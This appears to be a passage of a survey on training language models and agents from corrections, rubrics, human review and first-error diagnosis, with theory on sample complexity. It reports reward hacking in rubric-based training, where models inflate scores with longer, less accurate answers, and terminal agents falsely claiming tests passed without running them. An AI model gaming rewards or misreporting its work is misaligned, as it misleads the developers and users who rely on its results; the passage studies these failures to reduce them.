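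Yu and colleagues found that 200 corrected answers worked about as well as 2,200 rankings of whole answers. The rankings came from another project, so they may have differed from the corrections in quality as well as form. The comparison is also based on the number of labels rather than the hours of work, and rewriting several passages may take longer than choosing between two answers.

Ordinary DPO, without the extra weight on corrected words, did almost as well at 57.5%, a difference of three answers out of 146. Training hardly required marking the corrections, because the two versions of an answer differed only at those points. As in Winston's arch lessons, a single verdict that one version is better can locate an error if someone has prepared the pair carefully.

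### Scoring against a list of criteria

More recent work often gives the judging to a language model and supplies it with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, usually from a reference answer. The simplest reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

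Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one gets 1.3/2.0 = 0.65. The judge marks every criterion separately, but the training program adds up the marks. GRPO then applies the total to every token, so the training signal still doesn't identify which sentence lost the points.

In one experiment, the team used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The table shows a model's scores after training with different kinds of judging.

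| What the judge used to score answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The best rubric raised the score by 12 points compared with judging the answer alone, but a reference answer without any rubric achieved almost 8 of those points. HealthBench marks answers against a rubric, which may favour models trained on rubrics. In the main experiments, rubric training also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms. Generic criteria applied to every question, such as "response is concise", worked less well because they missed what each question needed.

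All the rubric results in the table come from a judge that read the whole list and then gave one score from 1 to 10. In the main experiments, a single score worked better than adding up separate marks. Much of a rubric's benefit may therefore come from telling the judge what to look for. But separate marks have other uses. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that marks on each criterion can be converted into a preference between two answers, but not the reverse.

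The gain also depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five different judges and got substantially different results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge, but giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers on which the judges disagreed did help.

Criteria that call for taste are weaker than firm rules. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), about two in five pairs of answers tied on the firm rules, and in those pairs the taste criteria favoured the better answer only 58–59% of the time.

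Even correct marks can distort the total if the judge gives them as probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one criterion 0.95 when an answer meets it and 0.05 when it doesn't, but gives another 0.6 and 0.4. Meeting the first adds 0.9 to the total and meeting the second adds only 0.2, although the two criteria have equal weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this problem.

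### Meeting the criteria with a worse answer

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a model can raise its rubric score without improving. It can exploit a judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric.

To measure a training judge's mistakes, researchers had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge newly credited the trained model with meeting. With a weak judge, the share of new credit on medical questions that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Many of the mistakes were credit given to answers that met only part of a criterion, such as stating one of two required facts.

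The strong judge didn't solve the problem of gaps. When the three checking models had the rubric, they preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2023. When they removed the reward for relevance, their model copied long stretches of the source passages and its completeness score rose sharply.

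*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to adding up the marks. Suppose a rubric for answers about a baby with a fever has five equally weighted criteria, three on how urgent the case is and two on home care. Answer A meets only the three urgency criteria and gets 3/5 = 0.6. Answer B misses only the urgency criterion on when to see a doctor and gets 4/5 = 0.8. If the urgency criteria count only when an answer meets all three, A still gets 0.6 but B gets 2/5 = 0.4.

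In the paper's experiments, ordinary rubric training raised a small model's rubric score on medical questions from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which doctors wrote to test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Shortening its answers by 42% didn't improve its score on the doctors' criteria.

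Grouping the same criteria and scoring each group only as a whole recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge read the full list and give one overall score recovered nearly 40%. The paper's full method also cancels a group's credit when an answer has a fault such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, still far below the untrained model, although it covered more of the rubric.

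A developer can look for this problem before training. The team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

These results don't apply to every kind of writing. Judges without a rubric overwhelmingly preferred the trained model's answers on writing tasks, and they disagreed with each other about science. Language models did all this judging, including the marking against the doctors' criteria. Using a single overall score doesn't avoid the problem either. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier work in which training too hard against an ordinary reward model also made answers worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one countermeasure, leaving out a random selection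 of criteria at each training step so that a model can't settle on a formula that satisfies a fixed list.

### Whether people correct what they are shown

Marks and corrections from paid annotators are expensive, so developers may want to collect them from a system's existing users. This works only if those users check the parts they see. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this with an AI judge that scores teaching videos, with reasons, from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing.

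Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had secretly replaced some AI scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. The analysis covers 26 of these planted errors and 80 scores that the AI had got right or nearly right.

| | Planted errors | Correct AI scores |
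|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | 312 | 960 |
| Expert disagreed with the AI | 44% | 10% |
| Expert changed their own score | 21% | 17% |

The experts' agreement ratings separated planted errors from correct scores with an AUC of 0.77. However, the experts changed their own scores almost as often when shown correct outputs as when shown planted errors. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own scores.

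But the experts could change only their own earlier scores, so the 21% isn't the rate at which they corrected the AI. An expert who had given a video a 4 and then saw a planted 1 was right to keep the 4. When experts did change a score beside a planted error, only 17% of the changes moved towards the planted score and away from the correct one.

The 44% is a better measure of checking, and it is low considering that the experts had to give an opinion on every score and the instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong. They noticed 55% of four-point errors, the largest possible on this scale, but only 29% of two-point errors.

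False alarms also matter for retraining. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 scores, 100 of them wrong, and one expert checks them all at the rates in the table. The expert flags 44 of the wrong scores and 90 of the correct ones, so only about a third of the flags are right. A developer who assumes that unflagged scores are correct would also put the 56 missed errors into the training data as correct.

Asking several experts would make the flags more reliable, but experts can all miss the same error. One video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct on first viewing, but the AI caught the mistake.

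### How often people intervene elsewhere

Asking for a correction can discourage people from reporting an error. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. People sceptical of AI caught more errors. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because a corrected figure is more useful for retraining than a rejection alone.

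Effort also affected choices in *OmniScribble* (2026), a study of a tool for animated sketches. The eight participants accepted most of the AI's proposals immediately, though five intervened at least once. They tended to fix small errors in position by hand because regenerating the whole scene could spoil the parts they liked.

People may also catch few errors when they supervise several AI agents. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human caught 12% of the sub-agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The human made only one fix personally. The agents caught many of the remaining errors themselves.

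Intervening rarely can be sensible when the AI is better at the task than the person. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with help from two AI responses, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both. They got 81.7% right, compared with just over a third on their own.

People can also rewrite almost all of an AI's draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports on 100 clinicians who sent 919 replies. They started from the AI's draft for 58% of the replies, and in more than half of those they kept at most a tenth of its text. Such edits are hard to use as labels because a clinician may rewrite a sentence to correct a fact or just to sound friendlier.

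Review works much better in some settings. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for cases where a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. The tool gave a finding on each legal requirement, with citations for reviewers to check. Reviewers with the tool made 47–62% fewer errors on three of the requirements and worked faster on most. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition software, cites evidence that human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in medical notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

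According to the same review, omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that is missing. Splitting an output into parts doesn't help with a part the system never produced. A fixed list of requirements may help, since a missing document then leaves an item unanswered.

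## AI agents at work: finding the first wrong decision

An AI agent can make dozens of decisions in a single task, such as which file to open, which test to order or whether to issue a refund. A verdict on the finished task covers all of them, so a task can be judged correct even if the agent made a bad decision along the way. Suppose a task has four intermediate decisions, each with an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, and none of them affects the final result. Then 59% of the correct results will follow at least one unsafe decision (1 − 0.8⁴).

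An agent's decisions change the situation that its later decisions respond to. It may have deleted a file or sent a patient home, so a reader can't always correct the mistake and redo the rest, as they could with one line of a maths solution. Developers who want to retrain an agent on a failed run therefore often look for its first wrong decision.

### Replaying 300 medical cases

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, measured how often AI systems reach an acceptable diagnosis through decisions that could harm the patient. They used 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 cardiology admissions from MIMIC-IV (a database of American hospital records) and 108 teaching cases from the ASCENT benchmark. They tested seven systems on the Chinese cases and four on the others.

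The team replayed each case as a series of checkpoints, with 1,298 checkpoints across all cases. In the hospital cases, the first checkpoint is admission, and each later day with new results adds another. The system receives the results available by then and its own earlier decisions, but never the doctors' opinions or plans. It has to give its working diagnosis, choose tests and treatments, and decide whether the patient should stay. At the last checkpoint, it also gives a final diagnosis.

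Raters scored each part of a decision using the evidence available at the time. Clinical validity runs from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and potential harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The whole decision gets the lowest validity score and the highest harm score among its parts, and the harm score also counts any urgent action the decision left out. A decision with a harm score of 2 or more is potentially unsafe. For example, a plan with five sensible tests and one drug that could cause serious bleeding in that patient would be potentially unsafe. The scores describe what could happen if someone acted on the decision, and no system treated a real patient.

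| Source | Acceptable final diagnoses with an unsafe decision on the way | Acceptable final diagnoses with an unacceptable decision on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 24.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 55.2% runs from 43% to 67%. The three sources aren't directly comparable. Data rules meant that two of the strongest models couldn't be tested on MIMIC-IV, and ASCENT cases average fewer than three checkpoints, compared with nearly six in MIMIC-IV. Longer cases give a system more chances to make an unsafe decision. But length alone doesn't explain the unsafe decisions, since 40.5% of the acceptable diagnoses at the Chinese hospital already had one in the first two intermediate checkpoints. The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether the systems were safer or less safe than the doctors who treated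 these patients.

The systems rank differently on diagnosis than on safety. Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but more of its acceptable diagnoses involved an unsafe decision. GPT-5.6 Sol got the final diagnosis right in 91.6% of the hospital cases, but 35.2% of those cases included an unsafe decision.

Another experiment shows even more clearly how little the final diagnosis can reveal about the decisions before it. The team gave five of the systems all the test results from the start, including results that did not yet exist at the early checkpoints. The share of acceptable final diagnoses hardly changed (77.8%, compared with 77.4% when the results arrived in order), but the share of runs with an unacceptable decision rose from 55.3% to 88.7%, because systems often acted on findings that a doctor could not have had at the time.

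### How far the ratings depend on an AI judge

The figures in that last experiment come from an AI judge, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored every decision in the study, but the percentages in the table are based on human ratings. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds independently scored each of 1,372 decisions from 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The team then weighted this sample to represent all 1,289 runs.

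The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians, and agreement between them was low (kappa = 0.21). Using the judge's scores alone would have put the hospital figure at roughly three-quarters instead of 55.2%.

The rankings depend more on the judge than the overall figures do. Chen and colleagues estimated each system's safety by applying the clinicians' rates for each kind of label to the mix of labels the judge had given that system's runs. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake about every system. The team planned to check this on its sample and to report the rankings only if it found no significant difference between systems.

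Clinicians also disagreed with each other. In a pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions that the judge had identified as first errors. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.16 on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm and 0.28 on whether it contained an error. They knew the patient's final diagnosis, which can make an earlier decision look worse than it was, although they were instructed to allow for this.

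### What happened after a correction

The team also tested whether feedback could help a run recover from an error. They stopped each run at the first error the judge found, then let the same system continue after different kinds of feedback. Clinicians rated the results for 150 of these errors.

| Feedback after the error | Error resolved at the next checkpoint | New unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
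|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with the problem, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

The bare rejection identified the wrong decision but worked no better than giving no feedback. The system also needed an explanation of what was wrong with the decision. The layout of the explanation made little difference, since the same content in ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of the errors.

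Resolving an error often did not make the run safe. After a correction, only 39.6% of runs resolved the error, made an acceptable or at least defensible next decision and avoided any new unsafe problem. In another 21.4%, the system fixed the original error but then introduced a new unsafe problem. Chen and colleagues suspect that some corrections went out of date. For instance, advice to withhold a drug until a blood test comes back may no longer be right once the result arrives. Claims unsupported by the new evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a correction, compared with 13% after a bare rejection.

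An AI model drafted the corrections, and the clinicians judged 72% of them valid. Like interventions on a concept model, each correction applied only to its own case and did not change the system's weights.

### Retraining a customer-service agent on its own failures

In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) turned corrections of this kind into training data. They work for Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, and wanted to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service with their own 31-billion-weight model. They first trained the model on logs of past conversations. After this training, it completed many more simulated cases but also produced more confirmed failures, so the completion rate alone would have been misleading.

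From then on, the model's own failures supplied the training data:

1. **Confirm the failure.** An outside AI model inspects conversations without knowing which system produced them. An independent reviewer then challenges its findings.
2. **Find the cause.** The fault may lie with the model, its written instructions, a tool, the inspection itself or the infrastructure. Only the model's own faults go into its training.
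3. **Fix the first wrong output.** The process finds the earliest decision that was unacceptable under the policy in force that day. It identifies the decision by the exact request and output in the logs, and removes everything after it from the training input.
4. **Write a repair.** Another AI model changes that one output as little as possible, using only facts the agent had at that point.
5. **Verify the repair.** Automatic checks confirm that the earlier conversation is unchanged and that any tool call is valid. A separate verifier checks that the fault was really the model's, that the repair corrects it and that the new output follows the policy. Failing any check rules the repair out.
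6. **Retrain.** The model writes a new output at the same point. A frozen copy of the model, which has the diagnosis and the repair, supplies the target probabilities for each token, much as in SDPO.

The limit in step 4 stops the model from learning to state information it doesn't have. In one example, a tool returned only the status "not picked up" for an order, and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The repair can remove that claim, but it can't add an order status that appeared in the logs later.

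Many failures are never used for training. If the earliest fault lies in a tool, the case goes to the tool's maintainers, even if the model made mistakes afterwards. Cases stay on hold if they have no unique first error or include images that nobody has verified. These exclusions keep bad labels out, but they also mean the model learns mainly from failures with a clear starting point.

After five rounds, the rate of confirmed failures in a fixed set of simulated cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The share of simulated cases completed correctly rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, still below GPT-5.4's.

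The same inspection procedure found the training failures and, on separate cases, measured the improvement. The model may therefore have learned partly to avoid whatever that procedure flags. Customer satisfaction is a more independent check. It started 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's and was 1.7 points above it in the latest period.

Jiang and colleagues also tried simpler ways of learning from a small set of verified repairs. When the model imitated the repairs directly, training collapsed. When it learned to prefer each repair to the original error, it started handing customers straight to human staff and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Even a precise, verified correction can therefore make a model worse if the training method doesn't suit it. These comparisons all use repairs, so they don't show how much better CARE is than training on whether each conversation succeeded.

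### Restarting just before a common mistake

Two other teams did compare their methods with training on outcomes alone. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, worked with terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a command line. They ran a four-billion-weight model in 2,017 practice environments while a larger model checked each step, flagging 12,746 as wrong. Eight types of error accounted for 52.1% of the wrong steps. The most common was making false claims about tests, such as saying that tests had passed without running them.

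MiRL starts new attempts just before one of these errors. An attempt earns a reward only if it passes the final tests and an AI judge finds that the agent avoided the error in its next five steps. Ordinary outcome training would also reward an agent that made the false claim and happened to pass.

The team compared this with outcome-only training that used the same number of environments (189) and started every attempt from the beginning. MiRL scored at least 4.2 points higher on Terminal-Bench Lite and at least 2.2 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also did well against a model trained on outcomes with a pool of about 14,600 environments:

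| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only, about 14,600 environments | 47.4% | 20.6% |
| MiRL, 189 environments | 51.8% | 21.3% |

The team used Terminal-Bench Lite to choose which saved version of the model to keep, so those scores are probably a little high. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a fairer test, and MiRL's lead over the larger training run on it is less than one task out of 89, so the result is better evidence for efficiency than for better final performance. MiRL needed 35% as many training attempts as the larger run, but that figure excludes the computation a 27-billion-weight model used to check thousands of steps beforehand.

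Both parts of the method raised the score on Terminal-Bench Lite. Starting just before the errors added 7.9 points, and the reward for avoiding them added 6.5. In new situations where the untrained model had made the same types of error, the trained model repeated them 43% to 57% less often on average, according to two AI judges. A developer could not have checked this from the pass rate alone.

### Dividing a failed run at its error

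In *Distill Until Divergence*, Huang and Zhu (2026) kept the outcome reward and added advice written after each run. In their method, ETRO, a larger model reads the finished run and summarises a good strategy for the task. If the run failed, the model also looks for the first decisive mistake that the agent never recovered from and writes a correction.

As in SDPO, the training program then compares each token's probability with and without the advice:

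advantage of a token = GRPO advantage + 0.001 × ln (probability with advice ÷ probability without)

In a successful run, the strategy summary serves as the advice for every turn. In a failed run, the summary applies to the turns before the mistake, and the correction to the turn with the mistake. After that turn, the second term is zero and the agent learns from the outcome alone. If the larger model finds no valid dividing point, the summary applies to the whole run.

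Huang and Zhu divided the runs because advice about the original plan may not suit the situation after a mistake. In failed runs, they compared the effect of the strategy summary with an estimate of each action's quality, based on the outcomes of similar actions. The correlation was 0.59 before the mistake and 0.01 after it.

The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-weight model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

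| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only (GRPO) | 62.0% | 65.7% |
| Strategy summary throughout, no dividing point | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Advice divided at a random turn | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Advice divided at the diagnosed mistake (ETRO) | 80.8% | 79.1% |

ETRO gained 18.8 points over outcome-only training on WebShop. The strategy summary without any dividing point accounted for 15.2 of those points, and locating and correcting the mistake added the other 3.6. The summary contains knowledge from a much larger model. On ALFWorld, which has 134 test tasks, the versions with and without the dividing point differ by only three tasks. The outcome-only figures come from earlier reports, so differences in set-up may also have affected the overall gain.

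The random division did better than outcomes alone but worse than using the summary throughout. In this experiment, marking the mistake in the wrong place was worse than not locating it at all.

### Declining a question or inventing an answer

Developers can't look for a wrong decision until someone notices the failure. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a system built at Apple that let people query a company database in ordinary language. A language model helped work out what the user wanted. The system then restated the question for the user to confirm, and a fixed program turned the confirmed question into a database query. The model could influence which question the system answered, but it never produced the figure in the answer.

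The system declined any question that didn't match a type the program could handle. This limited what people could ask, but they could see when it failed. When a language model writes the query, it may choose the wrong column or add up the wrong totals, and the user gets a plausible figure in a fluent sentence. A manager who can't read the query can't tell that the figure is wrong.

The two kinds of failure also give developers different material for improving the system. When the system declines a question, developers learn what it doesn't cover. When the record includes the question the user confirmed, they can check whether the user agreed to the wrong question or the program handled the right one badly. A fluent wrong answer produces no label unless someone works out the correct figure separately.

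The team also tried two more flexible designs. It abandoned the first, a model fine-tuned to turn questions into queries, and then tried an agent that used tools to look up the relevant terms before composing a query. Wu, who led the project, valued the agent's readable record of its steps most. That record is only a partial audit trail, because a model still composes the query and may compose a different one for the same question next time. The team decided against using the agent as the main system because it was slow and inconsistent, not because it was inaccurate. Wu describes how these designs fail but gives no accuracy or usage figures, so the account doesn't establish how often they fail.

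### Failures without a single first error

Most of these methods assume that a failed run has a first error that someone can find, but "first error" can mean several things. Suppose a programming agent edits the wrong file in step 3 and undoes the change in step 5. It skips the tests in step 8, then says in step 9 that they passed. Under CARE's rule, the first error is step 3, the earliest unacceptable decision. Under ETRO's rule, it is step 8, because the agent recovered from the earlier mistake. MiRL may flag steps 3, 8 and 9, and the false claim in step 9 belongs to its most common type of error.

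A missing action is even harder to assign to a step. Omitted urgent actions were the most common type of failure at the Chinese hospital, at 42.0%. If a patient needed a drug within two days and never got it, the error could be assigned to the first day, when a doctor could have given it, or to the second, when time ran out. Chen and colleagues handled this by setting a time window for each action, but clinicians can disagree about the window. Fan and colleagues' step checker had the same difficulty with agents that never looked something up.

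The AI judge sometimes finds an error where there isn't one. Clinicians reviewed the 150 first errors it had identified and confirmed only 84. Detailed corrections had a slightly larger advantage over bare rejections on those 84 than on all 150 (54 points compared with 49), so the false alarms don't explain why corrections worked. But if used for retraining, the other 66 could have taught a system to abandon acceptable decisions.

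A run may also contain several independent errors. In MiRL's practice runs, a stronger model replaced each wrong step so that the agent could continue, and the checker still flagged an average of about three wrong steps per run. Fixing only the first would have left the others. In CARE, a single failure can also have more than one cause, such as when an instruction is ambiguous and the model also applies it badly. Jiang and colleagues use the label "multi-cause or unknown" for failures whose cause they can't isolate.

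Developers can test possible repairs instead of blaming one step. Miao, Rong and colleagues (2026) did this in *KARMA* with an agent that recommends changes to online advertising. Each recommendation has a type (budget, bid or product) and a direction. The agent gets half the credit for the right type and half for the right direction, so raising a budget it should have cut scores 0.5. A program sorts failures into no action, wrong type and wrong direction, and links each to several parts of the agent's written knowledge that might have caused it.

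An AI model then edits up to three entries at a time. The system keeps the edits only if they raise the score on a separate set of cases by at least one point out of 100. Across 18 combinations of model and product category, the average score on unseen cases rose from 30.19 to 39.15, with no change to the models' weights. The score measures agreement with actions in past logs, not whether the advertising worked better.

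Developers could also check a suspected error by restarting the task from just before it, much as VinePPO does, but this is often impossible, even in software. Tian's team tried to recreate 640 starting points by repeating the recorded commands, and only 219 gave exactly the same output. Chen's team could replay a patient's records, but had no result to return if a system ordered a test that the real doctors had never run.

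## How much more data verdict-only training needs in theory

In most of the experiments so far, the kind of label changed along with something else, such as the amount of data or the help of a stronger model. Mathematicians can hold everything else fixed and ask how many more examples a learner needs to reach the same final accuracy when it is told only the outcome, instead of whether each step was right.

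Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with high probability. It does not include computing time or the cost of each label.

The answers range from fewer examples to exponentially more, because theorists have studied different learners under different assumptions.

### One rule applied many times

A language model writes a solution by applying the same next-token rule repeatedly. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) studies learning such a rule from either complete worked solutions or final answers alone. With final answers alone, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and for some rules it grows that fast. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of learnable rules, the number does not grow with length when the learner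 sees every step. A longer solution has more steps where the learner could make a mistake, but it also gives the learner more examples of the rule being applied.

In the worst cases, the gap between the two learners is ten times as large for 100-step solutions as for 10-step ones. But if every step is visible, a 100-step solution contains 100 labels, so the total number of labels grows at the same rate for both learners.

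Learning to give only the final answer can also take less data than learning the steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* includes a family of two-step rules whose first step is hard to learn but whose final answer is always 0. Learning the final answer therefore takes no examples, while learning the steps may take a great many.

### A ratio for 20 steps and for 100

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), studies a learner that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. The thesis derives that for a chain of n steps, outcome supervision needs about n / ln n times as many examples as process supervision.

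- 20 steps: 20 / ln 20 = 20 / 3.00 ≈ 6.7
- 100 steps: 100 / ln 100 = 100 / 4.61 ≈ 21.7

These ratios compare numbers of examples, not labels. With 20 steps, each process supervision example has 20 step labels, so process supervision uses 20 / 6.7 ≈ 3 times as many labels in total. If marking a step costs as much as giving a verdict, outcome supervision is cheaper even though it needs more examples.

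The proof uses n hypothetical solvers, each with one weak step in a different place. Each makes slightly fewer errors elsewhere, so all of them reach the right answer equally often. Step labels show more errors at the weak step, so the learner soon finds it. With outcomes alone, the learner has to search n possible places. Guo argues that the outcomes give some information about the location, as in a binary search, which reduces the number of examples needed from about n to about n / ln n.

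The ratio applies only if solvers that reason differently can still give the same answers equally often. If they can't, step labels add almost no information beyond the outcomes, and both kinds of supervision need about the same number of examples.

The thesis gives an upper limit on the error with step labels and a lower limit on the error with outcome supervision, but these limits do not produce the ratio. For 20 steps and 100,000 examples, they imply that outcome supervision needs only about 1.4 times as many examples. The rest of the ratio would have to come from the argument about the hidden weak step.

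Guo also measured the ratio on MATH problems and got 4.8, give or take 0.3. The solutions averaged 14.3 steps, and the formula predicts a ratio of 5.4 for that length, or 4.1 after allowing for wrong step labels. The measurement fits the formula reasonably well, but a result at one average length can't show how the ratio changes with the number of steps.

### Checking a car by its parts

The amount of data matters most when a system must almost never fail. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who both worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, compared two designs for self-driving cars in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). One was an end-to-end network that turns camera and radar signals directly into steering and braking. The other used separate modules to detect vehicles, find lanes and choose a manoeuvre.

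Suppose a car is allowed to fail on at most a fraction ε of its inputs. Just checking whether an end-to-end system meets this limit takes on the order of 1/ε examples. With far fewer, a system that fails twice as often as allowed would probably show no failures.

In a modular system, an accident may require several events at once. For example, a car ahead is dangerously close, the camera misses it, and the radar misses it too. Suppose each event has a chance of one in a million, and the others make it at most 10% more likely. The chance of all three is then at most

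1.1³ × (10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸

According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, a developer who sees none of the three events in about 16 million examples can be 95% confident that each is roughly that rare. Checking the same accident rate end to end would take nearly 10¹⁸ examples.

This saving depends on the 10% figure. Heavy snow could block the camera and the radar together, and a failure of one would then make a failure of the other far more than 10% more likely. To confirm the figure from data, a developer would have to observe how often the two failures coincide, which takes about as many examples as the method saves. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rely on prior knowledge instead, such as the fact that nearby cars are easier to detect. They also assume that the car almost never fails when all its modules work.

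Their proof covers the data needed to check a finished system. They think training an end-to-end system would probably take several orders of magnitude more data than checking it, but they do not prove this.

### Enough information but no practical method

A learner can have enough examples and still fail because its training method can't find the answer in them. In 2013, Gülçehre and Bengio reported a task that neural networks failed to learn until they received intermediate targets. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) summarises Gülçehre and Bengio's explanation that the targets keep training out of bad local minima. At a bad local minimum, every small change to the weights makes the loss worse, although much better weights exist elsewhere. Sample complexity does not measure this optimisation difficulty.

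Wies and colleagues studied a task that makes the difference especially clear. The learner receives a string of zeros and ones, say 128 of them. Only half the positions affect the label, and the learner doesn't know which half. The label shows whether the number of ones in those 64 positions is odd or even.

There are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ possible sets of 64 positions. Any wrong set gives the right label only half the time, so each example rules out about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 140 examples, the right set is almost certainly the only one left. Verdicts therefore contain enough information to identify the set, and if all the labels are correct, a standard method from algebra can find it quickly.

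Ordinary neural network training can't, because it relies on small improvements, and here a guess with 63 of the 64 positions right predicts no better than a coin toss. The ten-part judgement at the start was different because getting one part right gave a small average advantage, which enough verdicts could reveal.

Wies and colleagues added labels for smaller groups of the positions that count, starting with pairs, then groups of four, and so on up to all 64. For each pair label, the learner only has to find the right pair among 8,128 possible ones. Every later label combines two earlier ones. They proved that a simple network can learn the task from these labels in a polynomial number of updates, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length.

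They then extended the result to every task that a computer can solve in polynomial time, given enough intermediate labels. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these tasks are impossible for any polynomial-time method to learn from final answers alone.

*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) shows that learning can require relatively little data but a vast amount of computation. Suppose a learner has 100 problems, each with 20 hidden steps that are either 0 or 1. It could fill in the hidden steps in every possible way, train on each version, and use new final answers to choose the best result. At least one result should be good, because one version contains the true steps. The number of final answers needed grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but the learner would have to train on 2²⁰⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰²) versions.

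### When outcomes are almost enough

The strongest theoretical case for outcome supervision comes from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They proved that it is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, if the data cover the relevant situations. Their learner receives recorded attempts at a task and has to find a good strategy. Each attempt has one total score, which is the sum of step scores that the learner never sees. The method has three stages:

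1. Fit a model of the step scores so that they add up to the recorded totals.
2. Use the model to fill in the missing step scores on a second set of attempts.
3. Train on those attempts with any method that requires step scores.

In the first stage, the model could score one step too high and another too low without changing the total, but it can still find the best route. Suppose every attempt starts with A or B, passes through the same midpoint, and ends with C or D. A then C scores 5, B then C scores 3, and B then D scores 7. A must be worth 2 more than B, and D must be worth 4 more than C, so A then D would score 9, although nobody has tried it. We can't tell from the totals whether A is worth 2 and C is worth 3, or A is worth 4 and C is worth 1, but A then D is the best route either way.

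The reasoning works because attempts with different beginnings reach the same situation, and what happens next depends only on that situation.

### What it means for data to cover a task

The data also have to include the steps that a better strategy would take. Jia and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient C, which is the largest value, over all situations and steps, of

how often the new strategy takes the step in that situation ÷ how often the recorded attempts do

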